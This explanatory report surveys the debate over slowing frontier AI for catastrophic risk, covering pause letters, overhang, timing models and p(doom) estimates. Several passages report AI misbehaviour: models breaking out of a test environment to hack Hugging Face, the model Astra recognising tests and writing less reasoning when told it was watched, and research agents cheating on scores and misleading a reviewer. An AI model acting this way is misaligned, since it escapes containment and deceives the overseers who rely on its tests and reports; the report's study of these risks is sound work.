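# Slowing frontier AI because of catastrophic risk: the arguments, and their use in corporate and legal disputes

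## What does it mean to slow frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. Some researchers, politicians and company executives argue that this work should go more slowly because future systems could cause mass death or escape human control. Opponents answer that delay also harms people, that it lets less careful competitors take the lead, or that the companies asking for caution want to hold back their rivals. The argument began among researchers, and since 2026 lawyers and judges have also had to deal with it in court.

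Slowing frontier AI means deliberately reducing the speed of its development. One way is a pause, which halts a stated activity for a set time or until some condition is met. Another is pacing, in which development continues at a limited speed with checks before each step.

### Terms

"General-purpose" excludes systems that do one job, such as playing chess. "Most capable" is harder to define, and lawmakers have used computing power as a stand-in. SB 53, California's 2025 statute on frontier AI, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *California's SB 53*. Regulators can count operations fairly easily, but the total is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

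In the debate over slowing AI, catastrophic risk means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. The legal threshold in California (2025) is much lower: a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars in damage, which a bad industrial accident could reach. A developer that reports a "catastrophic risk" in the Californian sense is therefore not conceding that its models might end humanity, and quoting the report in a dispute as if it were such a concession would confuse the two meanings.

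People who fear a catastrophe mostly point to misuse, loss of control or conflict. Misuse means that a person or a state uses a model to do harm, for instance to design a biological weapon. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it. The usual suspected cause is misalignment, a gap between what the developers intended and how the system behaves. Conflict means a war that AI sets off or makes worse, for example because one state fears that another is about to gain a decisive lead. According to IISD, a sustainable-development institute, the International AI Safety Report 2026 instead sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks such as upheaval in labour markets, with no separate category for conflict.

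Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system at least as capable as humans at most intellectual tasks, but people use the term loosely. The news agency AP explains it as technology that surpasses humans at many tasks, while Elon Musk, testifying in 2026, said it meant AI "as smart as any human". A superintelligence would be far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In many arguments for slowing AI, AGI could lead to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems and each generation may arrive faster than the last.

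### The companies

The leading developers are rivals, and several were founded by people who distrusted another. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit with Musk as its main funder. According to AP, Musk testified that he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, whose AI laboratory, now called Google DeepMind, is led by Demis Hassabis. Researchers who broke away from OpenAI then formed Anthropic, which Dario Amodei leads. Musk fell out with OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and launched a competitor, xAI, in 2023. It has since merged with his rocket company, SpaceX, and is now called SpaceXAI. Meta, the owner of Facebook, also builds frontier models.

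Large sums are at stake. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). A slowdown that bound only one of these companies would move customers and investment to the others. That is why a call for caution from any of them raises questions about motive, and why rivals accuse each other. Musk sued OpenAI for betraying a promise to remain a nonprofit, and Altman accuses Musk of trying to hobble OpenAI to benefit his own AI company.

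### Forms of slowing

Proposals to slow down differ in who decides, in what slows and in what brings the slowdown to an end.

A company can decide on its own to slow down. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took the unreleased model out of internal use. A government can also impose the decision. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta are...*, reports that Anthropic suspended its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with US export controls.

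The most discussed form of slowdown is an agreement among several companies, but none has been completed. In August 2026, Siegler noted in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that no formal agreement to pause or slow down existed. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one. The leading labs would adopt a common measure called perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and would not push models past a set score until they could monitor them to a defined standard. According to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), Pachocki named no first threshold and no binding deal exists.

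A developer can slow a model's training, its internal use or its release. Anthropic most recently slowed training, postponing the pre-training of its next flagship model from November 2026 to January. Pre-training is the long and costly stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. OpenAI slowed internal use when it withdrew its prototype. It also slowed the release of GPT-5.6, delaying the full rollout and splitting it into restricted tiers after US officials had examined the model's capabilities.

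These choices guard against different dangers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count a delayed release as pacing, because capabilities inside the laboratory keep growing in the meantime. A later release gives defenders time to prepare for misuse by customers, but it does much less to protect against loss of control within the company. The Hugging Face intrusion, for example, started from an internal test.

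A date, a test result or a law can determine when a slowdown ends. Anthropic chose January, but Amodei said that he would extend the delay if progress on safeguards fell short by then, so January was the earliest it would end. OpenAI's safety policy, as Nolan described it in July 2026, relied on a test, and the company had pledged to pause development at the risk level it labels "critical" until it could build better controls. The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 depended on law, because Anthropic was complying with export rules that it could not waive.

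An end date is easy to check, but it may arrive before anyone has solved the problem that prompted the slowdown. A test ties the end of the slowdown to the reason for it, but someone has to judge whether the test has been met. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal under which developers would stop when evaluations found dangerous capabilities, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that labs should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". The sample is small, and most of the disagreement could be over which capabilities are "sufficiently" dangerous.

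### Four public calls

The best-known calls for caution came in four public statements between 2023 and 2026. Their signatories did not all want the same thing, though people often cite the statements together as if they did.

Only the earliest proposal demanded an immediate slowdown. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The institute, a nonprofit that physicist Max Tegmark and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped found, explained in its *FAQs about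 FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI...* (2023) that other AI research and the use of products already on the market could continue.

Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories within days, including Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total later passed 31,000. No industry-wide pause followed, and no government imposed a moratorium. Musk launched xAI the same year.

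Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, took nearly the opposite approach with its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023. It says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement doesn't mention slowing AI or request any specific action. Its brevity made it possible for the heads of the leading labs to sign, and Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all did. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world.

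The organisers said they wanted to open up discussion and make it common knowledge that serious people held this concern, and they succeeded. The warning also prompted discussion of motive, and on the same day the Los Angeles Times (2023) raised the possibility that it was a marketing ploy.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, went further than a call for a pause. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". They include Hinton and Bengio, but also Prince Harry, the conservative strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and some researchers from the frontier labs. The institute has published conflicting signature totals, with 71,390 on the statement's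 own site and 134,015 on the institute's list of open letters.

The scope of the proposed prohibition depends on which definition is used. The institute's preamble describes systems that would significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". Its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on...* (Hardin, 2026), refers instead to "most cognitive tasks", a threshold developers would reach sooner. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the statement, called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. That is a fair reading of the conditions, although nobody has specified how to establish that a consensus or buy-in exists.

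The institute also published a US poll in which 64% wanted no superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The 5% figure doesn't support that conclusion, because a person may want regulation and still want their country to develop superintelligence first.

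The prohibition was not binding, and the companies continued their work. *Pacing the Frontier*, written by employees of those companies, appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. The employees wrote that the leading developers "believe they could be close to automating AI research". They warned that capabilities might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for managing the pace of automated AI development.

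The signatories ask for a way to slow frontier AI, but they don't yet ask for it to be used. CNN's report, Gold (2026), *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown...*, overstated their request by opening with staff urging the government to slow AI down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

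The letter had around 1,200 signatories at first and more than 1,300 within a week. They included Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced an early count by company in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the...*. It listed 546 signatures from Anthropic, or 9.8% of its staff, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. The percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. Mowshowitz remarked that Musk's company was conspicuously missing.

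Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, objected that the wording played the danger down. If engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapse, he wrote, the authorities would close it. Mowshowitz thought the vagueness was deliberate and right, because it let people who disagree about how bad things are sign the same statement. He is probably correct about the tactics, but the vagueness also makes the signatures poor evidence of how likely the signatories think a catastrophe is, even though they are good evidence of support for preparing to slow down.

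OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the request. Google replied with a general sentence about developing AI safely, as Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt to...*, and Meta declined to comment to CNN. On 4 August, Gottheimer (2026), a member of Congress, backed the request in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* and also called for mandatory rules. A month later, a group of state lawmakers urged the labs to work together on pacing directly, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Geoff Penington, an OpenAI signatory, had already said that a coordinated slowdown would bring antitrust problems.

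### Soundness, sincerity and legal force

Disputes over these statements tend to treat three questions as one: whether the argument for slowing is sound, whether the person making it is sincere, and whether a court can act on it.

An argument for slowing frontier AI is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, whether or not the person making it stands to profit. Whether that person is sincere depends on what they believe and want, and the evidence for that is their conduct. Delaying one's own training run is stronger evidence of sincerity than signing a letter because it means giving up more, though a developer may still benefit from the delay if its competitors lose more.

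The two questions overlap in one case. When Amodei or Pachocki warns that AI research is close to automation, outsiders cannot inspect the internal systems behind the warning. Part of the argument then rests on the speaker's word, and the speaker's interests affect how much weight it deserves.

Whether an argument has legal force is separate from whether it is sound or sincerely held. A court needs a claim that the law recognises, a party entitled to bring it and a remedy it has the power to order. Sincere people with sound reasons may lack all of these, or may break competition law by acting together. In Musk's case against OpenAI, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." With the jury out of the room, she also observed that Musk was building a company in the same field despite the risks he described, which is a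 point about his sincerity. Musk's side nevertheless called Russell as an expert witness, and AP reports that he described a long list of AI's dangers to the court. Even if the jury believed all of his testimony, it would still have had to decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises to Musk.

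## Why would slowing down prevent a catastrophe?

The case for slowing frontier AI rests on four premises:

1. Continued development at the present speed carries a substantial risk of catastrophe.
2. The risk falls if safety work gets more time before more capable systems arrive.
3. A slowdown would in fact supply that time.
4. The reduction in risk is worth what the slowdown costs.

Opponents reject different premises. Some doubt the danger, while others accept it but think the time gained by a pause would be wasted, or that a pause would make the next jump in capability more abrupt. Only the last premise depends on how much would be lost by delaying, which is a separate question.

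Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that safety progress takes time. If developers lack that time at any stage, he argues, they may at the next stage build a system that destroys humanity. He adds that anyone who finds this scenario realistic and still rules out restraint has no plan for surviving it.

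### The danger at the present speed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and his colleague Nate Soares trace the danger to the way developers make AI. In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, they write that AIs are "grown rather than crafted". Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, and nobody writes the model's goals by hand. A model can therefore score well and still pursue something its makers did not want. They also expect thresholds in AI's intelligence, by analogy with the step from chimpanzee to human intelligence, which was gradual but left other animals no time to adapt. The analogy doesn't show where a threshold for AI would lie.

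*AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same training process. Developers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain, and training alters the numbers that contribute to bad results. On this view, training would almost surely remove a secret plan to harm people, because the plan adds complexity without increasing the model's reward.

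That only works if the scoring catches bad behaviour. A model that recognises a test can behave well in it and differently elsewhere. Rodriguez reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that safety testers found OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test. When the testers told Astra that someone was reading its reasoning, it wrote much less of it down. Good test results are therefore weak evidence that Astra had no hidden aim, though these findings don't prove that it had one.

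The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the premise more broadly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, they argue that AI will resemble earlier technologies. In slides on the same work, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to come "over decades" and describes preparation for catastrophic risks as on track. But they say they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to quantify probabilities, so even if they are right about the median, the risk of a catastrophe could still be large enough to justify slowing down.

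Their policy argument is harder to answer. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they warn that drastic interventions against superintelligence will "make things much worse" if AI turns out to be normal technology, with inequality among the likely harms. They prefer resilience, or strengthening defences throughout society. In their later essay, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, they argue that trying to stop the spread of AI is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. They also concede that policymakers who fail to invest in resilience may have to take extraordinary measures anyway. Resilience takes years to build, and a slowdown could provide some of that time, so the two approaches are less opposed than they appear.

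Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, has long argued that language models will not reach human-level intelligence, and that engineers will make their successors safe gradually, as they did with jet engines. If he is right about language models, pausing them would delay the wrong technology. The comparison with jet engines holds only if people survive each failure and learn from it, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the decisive failure would kill everyone.

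### What the time is for

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, made an early public case for slowing down in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She argues that even a year or two of delay would be valuable, because each extra year gives the world eight billion person-years and people need to use only a tiny part of that time well. The calculation is loose, because AI developers get the extra year too. Delay reduces the risk only if it slows dangerous work more than safety work.

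Safety work includes alignment research, testing, security and law. Alignment research begins with a failure, such as a model that lies under pressure. Researchers build a test that measures the failure, change the training and measure again. They then check that the fix works in situations the test did not cover and that it has not made the model worse at other tasks.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this work to AI agents. They chose ten failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score. The score was the geometric mean of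 the improvements on three to five tests, so a method scored zero if even one test showed no improvement. The researchers also kept one test hidden from the agents.

On that hidden test, the top-ranked method beat the original model for all ten failures. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. Between them they covered seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The study acknowledges that this comparison favours the agents. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

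In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a simulated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after full alignment training.

Monitors caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. None of the cheating produced a reported result.

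So safety work can progress quickly when a failure is easy to measure, but many important questions are hard to measure, such as whether a model that passes every test would still behave well once it had real power. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research on such questions may look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then trust a system they had failed to align. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to this kind of research. They also expect some failures to appear only after an agent has worked for days, so alignment could improve more slowly than capability. If they are right, somebody will still need time to run the long tests and check the agents' conclusions, even when research is automated.

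Testing needs time for a similar reason. Each newly discovered failure needs a realistic test that a model will not recognise as a test. Security work means protecting models from thieves and keeping agents inside their test environments, which OpenAI failed to do before the Hugging Face intrusion.

Legislation is probably the slowest of the four. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a day to greet another tree. He writes that in four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Grace is more hopeful about politics because opinion can change quickly as evidence accumulates, as opinion on Covid did in February 2020.

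People who agree on all this can still disagree about how much time is enough. Amodei has written that "with the right choices" developers can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to align a superintelligence, even with AI doing much of the research. Researchers can't settle this by experiment, since nobody has a superintelligence to test.

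### Does safety research need frontier models?

Belrose's main objection is that a pause would stop alignment researchers from learning. Researchers find faults by trying ideas on real systems, and a pause in 2023 would have limited them to GPT-4 or weaker models. Belrose points to the years before GPT-3 (2020), when researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and produced mostly theory. Belrose thinks much of that theory turned out to be wrong or irrelevant.

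The automated-research study gives this objection some support, since its agents ran on a frontier model that did not exist in 2023. But most of the experiments used small open models, and the remedies carried over to larger ones. A pause on new training would also leave existing models in place, and Rodriguez notes that researchers could keep studying them.

The objection therefore depends on when the pause begins. A freeze in 2018 would have deprived alignment researchers of nearly everything they now work with. They are far from understanding today's systems, so the loss from a freeze now would grow only as they ran out of things to learn from those systems. A long freeze would still eventually have the effect that Belrose fears.

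### How much time a slowdown supplies

Lifland and his colleagues modelled several forms of slowing and found that postponing one pre-training run by six weeks, while other research continues, delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

Waiting periods did better in the model. Under this rule, a developer must wait a set time before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future models. A 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months.

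These figures are medians from wide distributions, and the longer ones assume that developers apply the rule to every small improvement from January 2027. Lifland also favours a much longer slowdown than any company has offered, so a model in which company measures achieve little supports his case. The ranking is still plausible, because a waiting period slows the research itself, while researchers can keep improving their methods when a run is postponed.

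### The overhang objection

An overhang is unused computing power or methods that build up during a pause and allow a sudden jump in AI capability when the pause ends. Suppose that training methods become three times as efficient every year, and that a law caps each training run at 100 units of computing power for two years and then expires. Methods are then nine times as efficient (3 × 3) as when the cap began, so a run of 100 units matches one that would have needed 900 units at the start. If a developer has meanwhile bought enough chips for a run of 400 units, that run matches one that would have needed 3,600.

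The size of the jump depends on what the law allowed in the meantime. If developers kept training at the cap, their latest models already have the ninefold gain, and lifting the cap adds only the fourfold gain from extra chips. If the law banned all training, the whole 36-fold gain could arrive in a single run. Without a pause, developers might have made the same gain through a series of intermediate models, whose faults they could have found one at a time.

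Better chips would add to the jump, though estimates of how much vary widely. Belrose assumes that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, which means a 16-fold increase in ten years and about a 2.3-fold increase in three. A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* expects a 64-fold improvement in three years, assuming three new generations of chips, each four times better than the last.

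The post points out that people use "overhang" for different claims. Some mean that a pause does net harm, and others mean only that it helps less than it seems to. The second claim is much easier to defend, but it is no reason to reject a pause.

According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, an overhang does damage only if the restriction ends suddenly or developers evade it, and they then catch up with where they would otherwise have been. Full catch-up is unlikely because developers learn from each large training run how to do the next, and new models bring in revenue, investment and data that help build their successors. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, looked for a precedent in other fields and found none. This is mild reassurance at best, because few technologies have had a long pause during which an input kept improving.

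Yudkowsky and Soares reply that faster development does nothing to solve alignment. They add that Altman used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving quickly, then set out to build far more computing hardware. That may be evidence that he was insincere, but it doesn't show that the overhang argument is wrong.

Some forms of slowing largely avoid the objection. A ceiling that rises gradually does not end abruptly, and neither does a permanent rule that every large training run must pass a safety audit. Measures that make computing power more expensive, or slow the spread of ideas, reduce the stockpile. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, researchers propose a "hardwired pause" that would stop production of chips that can train frontier models. Factories would instead make chips that can only run approved models, and the older training chips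 would gradually go out of service. Developers would then have little hardware for a sudden jump.

Better methods are harder to hold back because, as Carlsmith notes, inspectors can find a large data centre more easily than an idea. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) uses the same threefold yearly gain. At that rate, a chip cluster one-ninth as large is enough to produce the same model after two years, so inspectors must watch smaller clusters each year. The proposal would therefore restrict chips and also restrict research on methods, which is a much greater intrusion into science than restricting chips alone.

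### Early or late

If a society can delay AI for only a limited time, it may do best to save that delay for late in development. Safety researchers learn more from systems close to the dangerous ones, so AI Impacts considers time more valuable "near the end." The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which counts only the interests of people alive now, who will die of other causes if AI does not help them. For many settings of his model, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and pause briefly before full deployment. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* explains that longer delays are worthwhile only when safety work advances at a moderate rate. If it advances very fast, the risk soon falls anyway, and if it barely advances, waiting achieves little.

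*An International Agreement* argues that a halt must come before developers train the dangerous system, and that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, so nobody can reliably tell how long a halt can wait. The later the halt, the more chips are already in circulation and the more AI can help find methods that make up for a shortage of chips.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the trade-off mathematically. Let *w* be the monthly hazard when a pause begins and *m* the rate at which research adds protection. After *v* months of pause, the hazard has fallen to *w*e^(−*mv*). If *m* were 0.1, for example, the hazard would halve in about seven months, and if *m* were zero, no pause would reduce it. A pause works in this model only if it begins before the hazard exceeds an agreed ceiling, lasts long enough to keep the hazard below that ceiling once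 development resumes, and ends before the developer loses its lead over competitors. A pause that starts after the hazard has crossed the ceiling fails however long it lasts. In one worked case, any start before month 17.2 is early enough. Nobody can measure *w* or *m* with any confidence, so the model clarifies the choice but can't provide a date for starting a real pause.

Carlsmith wants society to build "the brakes" now and use them if stronger evidence of danger appears. *Pacing the Frontier* asks for much the same. This is the most persuasive answer to the timing problem, because monitoring and agreements take years to set up and are useless if they arrive after the warning. Somebody would still have to decide when to slow down, and the difficulty of predicting danger is a reason to leave a safety margin.

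### The burden of proof

When the evidence is this uncertain, much depends on who has to prove their case. Belrose argues that those who want a pause must show that its benefits would clearly and significantly outweigh its drawbacks, because governments do not pause most new technologies. Grace replies that restraint is common, citing human cloning, nuclear energy and the moratorium that recombinant DNA researchers imposed on themselves in the 1970s. She also cites the US ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban shows that governments do hold back valuable technologies, and that doing so can cause great harm.

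Advocates of caution often invoke the precautionary principle. Under the mild form that governments adopted at Rio in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions require whoever proposes a risky activity to prove that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong principle forbids every option, including inaction, because regulation creates risks of its own. A pause on AI might delay a cure for a disease or hand the lead to a reckless competitor, so anyone who applied the strong principle consistently would have to forbid the pause too.

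Sunstein did defend a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can estimate. Under it, regulators pay special attention to the worst case but still weigh the downsides of avoiding it. Loss of control over AI is plausibly such a risk. The principle supports some precaution against it but doesn't determine how much, because a long global halt might carry catastrophic risks too. Belrose fears that a government strong enough to enforce such a halt could become a permanent tyranny.

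In the journal *Science* in 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and their co-authors argued that frontier developers should have to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do. The developer would submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that others can check. The demand is reasonable in principle, since developers create the risk and know most about their systems. But AI regulators lack the decades of crash data and the established tests that aviation regulators have. Lifland, who wants a slowdown, doubts that safety cases are the right tool for it yet, and expects disputes over individual models to be unavoidable while risk assessment is so immature.

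When tests are this weak, whether a model is released can depend entirely on who has the burden of proof. Rodriguez reports that Astra's testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. Under the rule Bengio and Russell propose, the testers' uncertainty would have been a reason to hold the model back.

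## What does a p(doom) figure measure, and can it justify a decision?

When tests cannot show whether a system is safe, another option is to ask well-informed people how likely a catastrophe is. AI researchers call a person's answer their p(doom), after the mathematical notation for a probability. The number expresses a degree of belief. It cannot be calculated from past cases, as an airline's accident rate can, because there is no record of how many civilisations built advanced AI and survived.

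A p(doom) figure is incomplete without the outcome, time period and assumptions its author had in mind. A headline could report all three of the following estimates as "experts see a 10% risk of doom". In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The same month, AI Impacts published a survey in which the median AI researcher gave 10% for extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, with no time limit. A few months earlier, an expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* had given a median of 10% for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, assuming rapid AI progress.

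### Outcome, period and condition

Extinction, strictly speaking, means that no human remains alive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes this from the collapse of civilisation. People live all over the world and some depend little on modern infrastructure, so an AI system that wrecked global institutions would still need another way to kill the survivors. Disempowerment is a third outcome, in which everyone might survive but have no say over the future. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Nate Soares calls literal extinction the most likely outcome. Amodei gave Axios a figure of 25% in 2025 for things going "really, really badly", which could cover any of these outcomes.

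The estimate is much higher when less severe events count. The experts on the 2026 panel gave a median probability of 62% for an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. They gave 5% for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by the same date, even if progress is rapid.

Many people give a figure without stating a time period. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at about 50% without saying by when, as *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out. The period can also change when journalists report a figure. The text of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly gives the period for Hubinger's estimate as "the next decade", but the summary above it gives "this decade", which is about six years shorter.

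Reports of a p(doom) figure can easily omit its conditions. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave a figure of 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, in Common Dreams, includes Hubinger's qualification that "the risk from present models is low", but Axios and the Los Angeles Times left it out. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that month, gave no percentage, but he expects humanity to lose control permanently if someone builds superintelligence without better alignment. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

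Someone can honestly give several different p(doom) figures without changing their beliefs. Suppose they think the risk is 70% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and they see a 50% chance of a slowdown. Their overall estimate is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%. They could quote any of these three risk figures, depending on whether they took the question to assume a slowdown, no slowdown or neither.

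| Who and when | Figure | Outcome | Period | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none | none |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | over 10% | human extinction | ten years | none for the figure itself |
| Irving, 2026 | about 50% | human extinction | none | none |
| Williams, September 2026 | 70% | human extinction | three years | no regulation or coordinated slowdown |

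### Yearly and cumulative risk

In March 2026, at a hearing before the trial of Musk's case against OpenAI, a lawyer for OpenAI said that Stuart Russell had put the risk from AGI at 1 to 3% a year over ten years, Local News Matters reports. That works out to a total risk of about 9.6 to 26% over the decade. Humanity can only die out in the third year if it has survived the first two, so the total is found by multiplying the chances of surviving each year and subtracting the result from 100%. Reading the yearly figure as the total gives 1 to 3%, which is far too low, and multiplying it by ten gives 10 to 30%, which is somewhat too high.

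If the risk is *r* in every year, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *r*)^*n*, and the cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. At 1% a year, the chance of surviving ten years is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, so the cumulative risk is about 9.6%. At 3% a year, the chance of surviving is 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.737, so the cumulative risk is about 26.3%. Over fifty years, the same yearly risks give cumulative risks of about 40% and 78%.

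A cumulative risk can also be converted into a yearly one. Spread evenly, Hubinger's estimate of 10% over ten years is about 1.05% a year, roughly seven times the yearly risk of about 0.14% implied by a 10% risk by 2100.

The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year, which few people believe. Most accounts of an AI catastrophe put the danger around when developers first build a system that can escape their control. The risk might be close to zero until then, high for a few years, and low again if humanity survives. The formula is still useful for comparing two people's figures, but it can't be used to predict when the danger will come.

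### What the surveys found

The largest body of evidence comes from the survey that Katja Grace leads for AI Impacts. In 2023 the group wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). In one version of the question, the organisers asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A minority gave very large numbers, which raised the mean well above the median.

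The organisers gave other respondents, chosen at random, a slightly different question. One version added a limit of 100 years. Another asked only about a catastrophe caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a median of 5% for the first and 10% for the second. The median for the loss-of-control version should have been no higher than the one for the general question, because it covers only some of the ways in which AI could bring about the same outcome. Naming a cause seems to have made the outcome feel more likely.

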